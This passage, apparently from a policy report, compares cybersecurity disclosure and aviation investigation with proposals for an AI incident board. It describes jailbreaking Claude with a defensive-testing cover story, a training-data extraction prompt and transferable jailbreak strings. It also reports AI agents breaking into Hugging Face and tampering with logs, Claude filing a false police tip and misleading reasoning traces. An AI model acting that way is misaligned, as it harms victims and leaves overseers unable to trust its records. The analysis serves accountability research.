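The Act lets police use the information companies share, but it doesn't give victims a right to information that police find. This mattered in July 2021, when an affiliate of REvil, a Russia-based criminal group, attacked customers of Kaseya, a Florida software company. Kaseya's VSA program lets IT contractors manage their clients' computers remotely. The attackers used it to spread ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until someone pays for a key. The attack directly hit between 50 and 60 Kaseya customers, but many were contractors whose clients were also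 affected, bringing the total to about 1,500 businesses. The attackers demanded $70 million.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April | Dutch researchers tell Kaseya about flaws in VSA |
| 26 June | Kaseya fixes the flaw later used in the attack, but only on its own cloud service |
| 2 July | Attackers strike customers who run VSA on their own servers |
| 7 July | The researchers publish limited details |
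| 11 July | Kaseya releases the fix for customers' own servers |
| 13 July | REvil's websites go offline |
| 21 July | The FBI gives Kaseya the key |
| 22 July | Kaseya releases a decryption tool |
| 21 September | The Washington Post reveals the FBI's delay |

The attack came during a coordinated disclosure. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group, had privately reported one of the two flaws that the attackers used, according to its *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (2021). The fix for customers' own servers was due on 7 July, five days after the attack, according to CRN's *Kaseya Was Warned In April Of Vulnerability Exploited By REvil Gang*.

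REvil's affiliate attacked on the 87th day after the report, just inside Project Zero's usual limit. A 45-day deadline would have passed in May, when that flaw had no fix, so publishing then might have helped other criminals. The private work was still useful. According to the timeline in DIVD (2021), the volunteers gave Kaseya a list of exposed servers on 4 June, and on the day of the attack they scanned the internet again and warned the owners. Over the next two days, the number of servers they could reach fell from more than 2,200 to fewer than 140. Kaseya had also told customers to switch their servers off, so DIVD's work does not account for the whole drop. DIVD published the full technical details in April 2022, long after the fix.

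The FBI had meanwhile got into REvil's servers and obtained a key that could unlock the victims' files. With the agreement of other agencies, it held the key back for almost three weeks. According to the Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Why The FBI Held Back a Ransomware Decryption Key for 19 Days*, the FBI waited because it was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to tip the group off, and because a government assessment had found the damage less severe than officials first feared.

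Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, gave another reason at a U.S. Senate hearing on the day the story appeared. He said that keys need a lot of testing and that turning one into a usable tool takes engineering. When the committee's chairman asked whether the key had simply not been ready, Wray declined to answer, citing the continuing investigation.

Testing probably explains little of this delay, although it is a fair concern because a faulty tool could destroy the files it is supposed to recover. Kaseya hired Emsisoft, a security firm that already knew REvil's software, and Emsisoft took ten minutes to extract the key, build a new tool and test it. Emsisoft's chief technology officer said that starting from nothing would have taken about four hours.

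Meanwhile, victims had to rebuild their systems. CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks* describes JustTech, an IT contractor whose teams worked 18-hour shifts for more than a month to restore its own and its clients' computers. JustTech's owner told the Post that clients cried as they asked whether their businesses would survive. Analysts put the avoidable recovery costs in the millions of dollars, though no precise total is public.

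Officials defended the decision at a House hearing in November. MeriTalk reported that Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, described a balance between acting so early that the criminals escape and waiting so long that there are too many victims. Bryan Vorndran, head of the FBI's cyber division, could not say whether the bureau had analysed what the delay cost the victims.

That analysis would have been central to the decision. Suppose each day of delay costs victims $1 million, and a successful operation would save future victims $100 million. Waiting ten days would cost victims $10 million, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Once REvil's websites went offline on 13 July, without US intervention, the FBI had much less to gain by waiting. Yet it held the key for another eight days. It may have hoped the group would soon return,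 but nobody has publicly explained why it kept waiting.

Representative Jim Langevin told Wray that police would not keep firefighters out of a burning building to preserve evidence of arson, according to SC Media's *Langevin to FBI*. The comparison is persuasive for a victim whose files are already locked, but it leaves out the FBI's best reason to wait, which was to protect the people REvil would attack next.

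The planned operation never took place. REvil returned in September and claimed at least eight new victims, and a joint operation by several governments reportedly forced it offline in October. Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, on 8 October, according to Axios' *U.S. charges two suspected ransomware hackers* (2021). US prosecutors charged him over the Kaseya attack, and a US court sentenced him in 2024 to 13 years and seven months in prison. Prosecutors also seized $6.1 million from another suspect. These successes came after the victims had the key, so releasing it evidently did not ruin the investigation.

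Kaseya's cooperation helped the FBI identify and help many victims, according to the deputy attorney general, who is quoted in JURIST's *US Justice Department charges men from Ukraine and Russia with ransomware attacks* (2021). But SC Media's *Kaseya denies paying ransom as reports of NDAs surface* describes reports that the company made customers sign non-disclosure agreements before they could have the decryption tool. Kaseya declined to comment on this. If the reports are right, customers who urgently needed their files had to give up the right to discuss what had happened, and other companies lost a chance to learn from them.

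The House Oversight Committee (2021) asked the FBI for a briefing on its legal and policy reasons for withholding the key. Any answer it received does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what rule the FBI would apply next time.

### A review board without legal powers

In May 2021, US President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to learn from major cyber incidents and publish its findings. The board began work in February 2022 with 15 members from government and industry. It could not compel anyone to talk or produce documents. Companies mostly cooperated anyway, though this is less surprising for large government suppliers than for other companies.

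Its most important report, published in April 2024, examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors and that its security culture needed an overhaul.

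The Board also got Microsoft to correct its public explanation of how the key leaked. In September 2023, Microsoft had said the key probably leaked through a file saved after a crash. It later told the Board that it had found no such file containing the key, but it left the explanation online for months and corrected it in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents also failed under further examination, which the company did itself.

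The State Department had discovered the intrusion because it paid extra for detailed logs that many other customers did not have. After the attack, Microsoft agreed to give more customers those logs without charge. Few AI customers could make a similar discovery, because the developer usually keeps the model's reasoning private.

The Board could persuade a company as powerful as Microsoft to answer questions, but it was not fully independent of government. Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, but the Department of Homeland Security gave it a different first case and it never examined SolarWinds. Some members also worked for competitors of the companies under review, though they could step aside. In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees, including the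 Board's members. This ended the Board's unfinished investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies.

### The GTG-1002 report

Like ordinary security firms, AI companies also find attacks by other people. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They persuaded Claude to help by saying that it worked for a security company carrying out defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

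In its report of 13 November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at only four to six important points in each operation. Claude made the attackers' work harder by claiming to have found passwords that turned out not to work.

Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities during a ten-day investigation. It did not name the authorities or describe what it gave them. The public report explained the stages of the attack but contained no transcripts, victims' names or indicators of compromise.

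Security researchers objected to that last omission. Kevin Beaumont, a well-known critic, pointed out that the report had no indicators and described standard techniques that defenders already had tools to detect. Without indicators, other companies could not check for the same group, and outsiders could not test the attribution to China. BleepingComputer, a security news site, said its requests for technical information went unanswered. Anthropic appears not to have replied publicly in any detail to the complaint. It did correct one figure the day after publication, changing thousands of requests per second by Claude to thousands in total, often several per second.

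Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the indicators in September, when publishing them might have shown the attackers what it had seen. Those reasons were weaker two months later, because the group knew by then that it had lost its accounts. Even if the group had abandoned its old servers, other companies could still have searched their September logs for the servers' addresses. Anthropic may have shared indicators privately with governments and other firms, but that would have helped only those recipients.

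Indicators would not have been enough to check the claim about how much of the work Claude did, because that requires the transcripts. Independent safety researchers would also want the wording of the cover story, to test whether it works on other models. Anthropic could have published an excerpt without naming a victim. Its later release of the PyPI transcript shows that it can remove sensitive details.

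### AI flaw reports and safe harbours

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) want AI companies to adopt a version of coordinated disclosure. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, brought together more than 30 specialists in AI, security and law, including Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database. The paper proposes a standard flaw report that records the system and version used, what happened, which policy the behaviour seems to violate and how to reproduce it. If a flaw appears only some of the time, the reporter should include statistical evidence. A central body would pass each report to all the developers concerned.

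Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and promise a safe harbour to researchers who follow stated rules. An earlier proposal, by Longpre and others in 2024, called for a legal safe harbour, which would stop companies from suing over good-faith research, and a technical one, which would stop them from closing researchers' accounts. The technical one matters because automated systems can wrongly flag a test as an attack. The image company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its generator reproduced scenes from films.

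The main argument against a broad safe harbour is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues would judge researchers by their conduct, such as whether they avoided harming users, limited the private data they accessed and reported what they found. That is sensible, but a company often cannot assess someone's conduct until the test is over, and it may suspend the account before then. A quick appeal to an independent reviewer would reduce the harm from mistaken suspensions.

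AI companies have adopted some of cybersecurity's practices for disclosing flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on its biological safeguards, but required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings, so only OpenAI could learn from them. Google started a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, but excluded jailbreaks and problems with a model's content, which it asked users to report through the product.

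The EU's code of practice goes further for companies that sign it. Signatories must give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, and must not retaliate legally or technically against those who follow the rules. Signatories can delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a systemic risk. This limit is the closest equivalent in AI to a disclosure deadline, but the code protects only evaluators whom a company has accepted.

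### Why model behaviour is harder to patch and publish

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it would eventually print text it had memorised from its training data. Some of this text contained real people's contact details. By spending about $200 on queries, they extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. ChatGPT soon began refusing such requests.

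The researchers warned that blocking this trick did not solve the problem, because the model had still memorised the text and another prompt might bring it out. A programmer can add a missing password check and show that it works, but nobody can point to a single line of a language model that makes it reveal an email address. The developer can filter the output or train the model further, but either approach may miss a different wording, and more training can change the model's behaviour in other ways.

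It is also hard to prove that a fix has worked. A model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. If a researcher repeats a test 1,000 times after a fix and sees no failures, she can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A model that handles a million such requests a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day at that rate. She may not be able to test at all if the company has already withdrawn the version that failed.

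Publishing a flaw found in one company's model can also endanger other companies' users. Zou and colleagues (2023) used openly available models to find strings of apparently meaningless characters that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings worked on commercial models, succeeding on 87.9% of test requests with GPT-3.5 and 53.6% with GPT-4, but only 2.1% with Claude 2. A researcher who agrees on a publication date with OpenAI alone therefore has not protected everyone at risk. Flaws in models that anyone can download are even harder to fix, because developers cannot make users replace old copies.

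For some AI incidents, however, publishing is safer than it is for software bugs. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, there was no attack for others to copy, nor is there when an agent breaks into a website without being asked. A developer may need a few days to warn the victim and remove private data, but it need not keep the behaviour secret until it has a complete fix, which may never exist. Other developers could start testing their own agents in the meantime. If a prompt can be used to attack many models, it makes more sense to publish a description of the flaw and give the exact wording only to developers and vetted researchers.

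## Aviation: keeping safety investigation apart from punishment

An honest account of a mistake could cost a pilot or air traffic controller their licence or put them in court. Many report their mistakes anyway because aviation authorities promise not to use the reports against them. The United States also separates safety reporting and accident investigation from enforcement. The space agency NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules.

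### Reports that reach the regulator without names

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood their approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to the lack of information sharing that the crash investigation revealed.

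The FAA tried collecting safety reports itself in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect them instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and has received over 1.5 million reports, according to the flight training site Boldmethod. The FAA still pays for it.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in a flight describes what happened on a form for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may phone with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing, and remove other identifying details from the account. The FAA never receives the original, according to AOPA's *Legal Briefing*. The de-identified report can go into a database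 that anyone can search, so outside researchers can read individual accounts, whereas the state AI laws will give them only yearly totals. NASA also publishes periodic findings, as the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* describes, and alerts whoever can fix an urgent hazard.

The protection for reporters is limited. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use a report, or information derived from it, to discipline anyone, but the FAA can act on evidence it gets elsewhere, such as radar data. A pilot who has filed a report can then ask the FAA to waive the penalty, though the violation may still go on record. According to NASA, the pilot qualifies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had no violations in the previous five years, and the event does not call the pilot's competence into question. The report must also reach NASA within ten days.

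The promise does not cover accidents or crimes such as hijacking and drug running. NASA passes on reports of either with the reporter's name attached. Under the FAA's *AC 00-46E* (2011), since replaced, reports of crimes went to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, and the FAA received both. These exceptions make the immunity easier to defend, because it never shields someone whose mistake caused a crash.

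AOPA says pilots often file to get the waiver. Some probably describe their own conduct generously, but even a self-serving account can reveal a confusing runway sign. This motive is a bigger problem for anyone counting reports, since stricter FAA enforcement could increase the number of reports without any change in how people fly.

The waiver is valuable to pilots because they hold licences. AI engineers do not, so an AI version would need a different incentive. An OpenAI employee who had noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 and wanted to tell an outside body would have worried about being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The law would have to protect that employee from the company rather than from a regulator. It should also let individuals report directly to the outside body, because warnings raised inside a company may not reach its leaders, as happened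 at OpenAI.

### Evidence from Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark provides the best-known evidence that protecting people who report mistakes changes their behaviour. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. In 2000, the head of the controllers' association explained on national television why members kept quiet about mistakes, and parliament changed the law the following year.

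The new law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and promised immunity to controllers who reported in time. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or gross negligence. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, said in 2003 that Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

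The increase from 15 to 980 exaggerates the effect. Naviair also counted losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, and reports of those rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The earlier total seems to have consisted of these serious events, while the 980 included many lesser ones. The threefold rise in losses of separation reported is the fairer comparison, and it is still large.

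The rise in reports may have had several causes. Controllers could now be punished for failing to report, so part of the rise may be due to the new duty rather than the immunity. Naviair also promoted the system heavily, and there was no similar country without the law to compare with. The rise also does not prove that flying became safer. The Danish figures support combining compulsory reporting with immunity, which is relevant to AI because the state laws require reporting without granting immunity.

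A Dutch prosecution seems to have discouraged incident reporting. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead. They stopped in time, and nobody was hurt. Dutch prosecutors later charged three air traffic controllers. An appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. Bert Ruitenberg, a Dutch controller who worked on safety for the international controllers' federation, wrote in 2002 that incident reports had fallen by half in the year after the prosecution.

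Ruitenberg's federation wanted more protection for controllers, and his figure is another before-and-after comparison. But reports rose in Denmark when the threat of punishment eased and fell in the Netherlands when it became real, so fear probably explains at least part of both changes. The light outcome in court evidently came too late to reassure controllers.

### What the NTSB can demand

The NTSB has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and selected accidents in other kinds of transport, but it cannot make safety rules. Under its rules, as reproduced in Chan Robles' *Title 49*, its investigations have "no formal issues and no adverse parties" and do not decide anybody's rights or liabilities.

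The Board can still compel cooperation by issuing subpoenas, entering accident sites, inspecting company records and testing parts. *Title 49—Transportation* (GovInfo) lets it sue a company that refuses an inspection, or ask the attorney general to sue. Its investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies, and the Board's rules (FindLaw) also give it the first right to the wreckage. Anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison.

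But even with a subpoena, investigators cannot obtain a record that nobody made or kept. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Investigators wanted to know who had removed and refitted the panel at the factory, but Boeing could find no record of the work. They also could not use the cockpit voice recorder to reconstruct the crew's response, because it kept only the last two hours of sound and nobody switched it off before the recording was overwritten. Congress has since required 25-hour recorders on many airliners.

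The Board must publish the facts and circumstances of each accident it investigates, free of charge. If a report takes longer than two years, the law, as published on GovInfo, requires the Board to explain the delay to Congress. Companies can object to the release of trade secrets, but the Board can overrule them if it thinks release would protect health and safety. It normally lets the company comment before it decides. Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. The Board may not release the audio, but it publishes a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident.

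OpenAI's agreement with METR gave OpenAI the final decision on redactions. Under the Board's rule, OpenAI could still have argued that publishing a passage of reasoning would help a rival train a model, but someone else would have decided whether readers needed the passage.

### Manufacturers as parties to the inquiry

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every engine and cockpit display, so it invites organisations to join an investigation as "parties". These are usually the airline, the manufacturers and the unions whose members were involved, and the FAA takes part by right. Parties supply engineers, help examine the wreckage and may submit their own view of the cause, but they do not take part in the Board's decision on the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party, and no party may release investigative information without permission.

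The arrangement gives the Board quick access to the people who understand the aircraft, but those people work for companies that may soon face lawsuits. RAND warned about this conflict of interest in a study of the NTSB published around 2000, and recommended that the Board use outside experts more. Families of the dead cannot be parties, so manufacturers see evidence long before the people who might sue them do.

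The NTSB can punish a party to an investigation that breaks the rules. In June 2024 Boeing discussed details of the Alaska Airlines investigation with reporters and speculated about the cause. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing, but Boeing still had to supply evidence. In an AI investigation negotiated with the company, by contrast, a serious quarrel could end the outsiders' access and leave the company with all the records.

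An AI board could use a similar system if it let the victim take part. Hugging Face's engineers, for example, could have supplied server logs and challenged OpenAI's account of the attack while the board controlled the inquiry. Independent safety researchers, such as those at METR, would fit better as experts working for the board, because a party to an investigation normally has to have been involved in the accident.

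### Lawsuits and suspected crimes

Federal law bars using any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. In practice, the Board and the courts apply this bar to the Board's conclusions about cause, and plaintiffs can often use investigators' factual reports. Plaintiffs can also demand the company's own documents.

The rule keeps the Board's opinion from being used to decide who pays damages, which makes it easier for the Board to stay out of lawsuits. It would do less to address the fear McGregor describes, that plaintiffs will use a company's frank records against it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the same problem with candid incident reports. Copying the aviation rule would still let plaintiffs use a developer's own report, and the rule does not cover criminal trials.

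The Board must also hand the lead in an investigation to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the Board's chair, finds that an "intentional criminal act" may have caused the accident, though the Board can continue its own work. Even if a crime is only suspected, the Board must help preserve the evidence when a federal police agency asks, and the agencies must promptly exchange appropriate information.

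Congress added the handover rule in November 2000, after the Board and the FBI had both investigated the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. The FBI looked for a bomb or missile for 16 months before concluding that there was no evidence of a crime. The Board eventually attributed the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank.

The rule would fit AI awkwardly but could still work. When Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems, the obvious explanation was a deliberate attack, so the FBI would have led the investigation under this rule. A week later, OpenAI discovered that its own test had caused the break-in, which made the case much more like an accident. The law sets out how the Board gives up the lead but has no procedure for taking it back. An AI law should include one, because investigators will often learn only later that no person intended the attack.

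| AI event | Closest category in aviation | Who would investigate under aviation's rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff notice the agents' message board | Hazard | No full inquiry; NASA would take a confidential report |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Accident that first looks like a crime | FBI in the lead at first, with the NTSB continuing its own inquiry |
| Claude sends police a false tip | Incident without injury or damage | NTSB if it chose to; NASA would take a confidential report |
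| The group GTG-1002 uses Claude for espionage | Deliberate crime | FBI |

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Good data and strong investigators did not prevent the worst US air disaster in more than two decades. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB found thousands of earlier cases of helicopters and airliners coming too close there. Bloomberg's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy on the failure of "entire organizations to evaluate and act on readily available data".

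The agencies had the warnings before the crash, much as OpenAI had seen its agents misusing the package store before they reached Hugging Face. An AI reporting system would therefore need staff to look for patterns in the reports and someone with the authority to stop a dangerous practice.

The NTSB moved faster after the crash, issuing urgent recommendations in March 2025 that it says the transport secretary acted on immediately. The full investigation took a year and produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, the NTSB (2026) told Congress. METR published on the Hugging Face intrusion in under seven weeks, but its inquiry was much narrower. An AI board could also issue urgent advice early and take longer to investigate the causes. Models change so quickly that a report published after a year might describe one that no company still uses.

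The NTSB also criticised the government's own agencies, which would have been difficult for an office inside the FAA.

### Proposals for an AI board

Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that would have subpoena power but no regulatory role, and would have to publish its findings. The board would also run a voluntary system for anonymised near-miss reports, combining work that aviation divides between NASA and the NTSB. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

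Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres followed on 18 November with the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, it would publish its criteria for choosing cases, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says only that the board's reviews would not assign liability. The difference matters because a plaintiff can still read a board's findings to a jury even if the board blamed no one.

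Markey's design is closer to the NTSB and looks stronger than the ROOT CAUSE Act. Press accounts of the act mention rules on access to information but no subpoena power. Its proposed home, the Department of Homeland Security, is also a poor choice because the department dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025. An independent board would be safer, but not completely safe, since President Trump also removed the NTSB's vice chair that year. An article in Lawfare proposes an AI Security Review Board with subpoena power and members drawn from government, industry and civil society. They would work full-time, which would avoid the conflicts of interest that the Cyber Safety Review Board had.

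Both bills focus on cyber incidents, so neither board would be an obvious choice to investigate a case like the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The NTSB, by contrast, investigates aircraft accidents whether the cause was a failed part, a tired crew or bad weather.

The November elections may help Markey's version. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party seems eager to investigate technology companies. However, unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to start again. Televised hearings about technology executives would also differ greatly from an inquiry that assigns no blame.

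### What could transfer to AI

Congress could model an AI board's power to obtain evidence largely on the NTSB's. An equivalent of the NTSB's right to test parts would be especially useful, because METR could not run the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. With that right, a board could order the developer to preserve the model's weights and rerun the test under supervision.

A duty to preserve records would also work well for AI, since AI systems can easily log their own actions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Publication without a company veto would need only a clear statute, and the NTSB's procedure for trade secrets is a reasonable starting point.

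It would be harder to agree on what counts as an accident with AI. In aviation, an accident means that someone died or was seriously hurt, or the aircraft was substantially damaged, between the time people boarded for a flight and the time they got off. Investigators can usually tell within hours whether an event qualifies.

In October 2026 three US agencies, including CISA, published voluntary guidance that defines a "super intelligence control incident". Hoefer explains that this is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such an event counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The agencies also define near misses and ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes.

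This definition is much better for learning than the states' thresholds, which mostly require deaths or enormous damage. It would clearly include the Hugging Face intrusion, and probably the visa applications that Claude submitted on the real State Department site after a practice form failed to load. But people can disagree about which actions are "significant", and nobody can tell whether an action was uninstructed without reading the instructions. The guidance also excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through hidden text in a document. An investigator might need the full transcript to tell whether this happened, so a board should be able to open a case before anyone has decided whether the incident meets the definition.

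Aviation also has standard flight recorders, which AI lacks. Regulators specify what an airliner's recorder must measure, so investigators can compare flights by different airlines. AI developers keep logs in their own formats and for different periods. A House bill would give NIST a year to write standards for AI agents, including tamper-proof logs, but the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

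Even with better logs, an AI transcript would be less reliable than a flight recorder. A flight recorder logs altitude and speed regardless of what the pilot believes, although instruments can be wrong, as the Army helicopter's altitude data was. The model writes its own chain of thought, which can mislead investigators, as it did in Anthropic's first account of Claude's break-ins. Agents can also tamper with records, as OpenAI's agents did. Investigators would need logs from machines the agent could not reach, and preferably from the victim as well.

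Aviation accidents are also few and hard to miss. The NTSB was handling more than 1,000 domestic investigations across all kinds of transport when it submitted a recent budget. Most of these investigations involve small aircraft and need only a few investigators. The NTSB had 416 staff in September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. By contrast, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents by October 2026.

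An AI board could investigate only a small share of such cases in depth. If it published its criteria for choosing them, officials would find it harder to avoid awkward cases. The board could also pick some minor incidents at random, so that companies could not predict which of their records an outsider would read.

A board can't use subpoena power to investigate an incident it doesn't know about, and victims such as Services Australia may not notice a break-in either. Congress would therefore have to require developers to notify the board promptly, and define incidents broadly enough to include events that have not yet hurt anyone.
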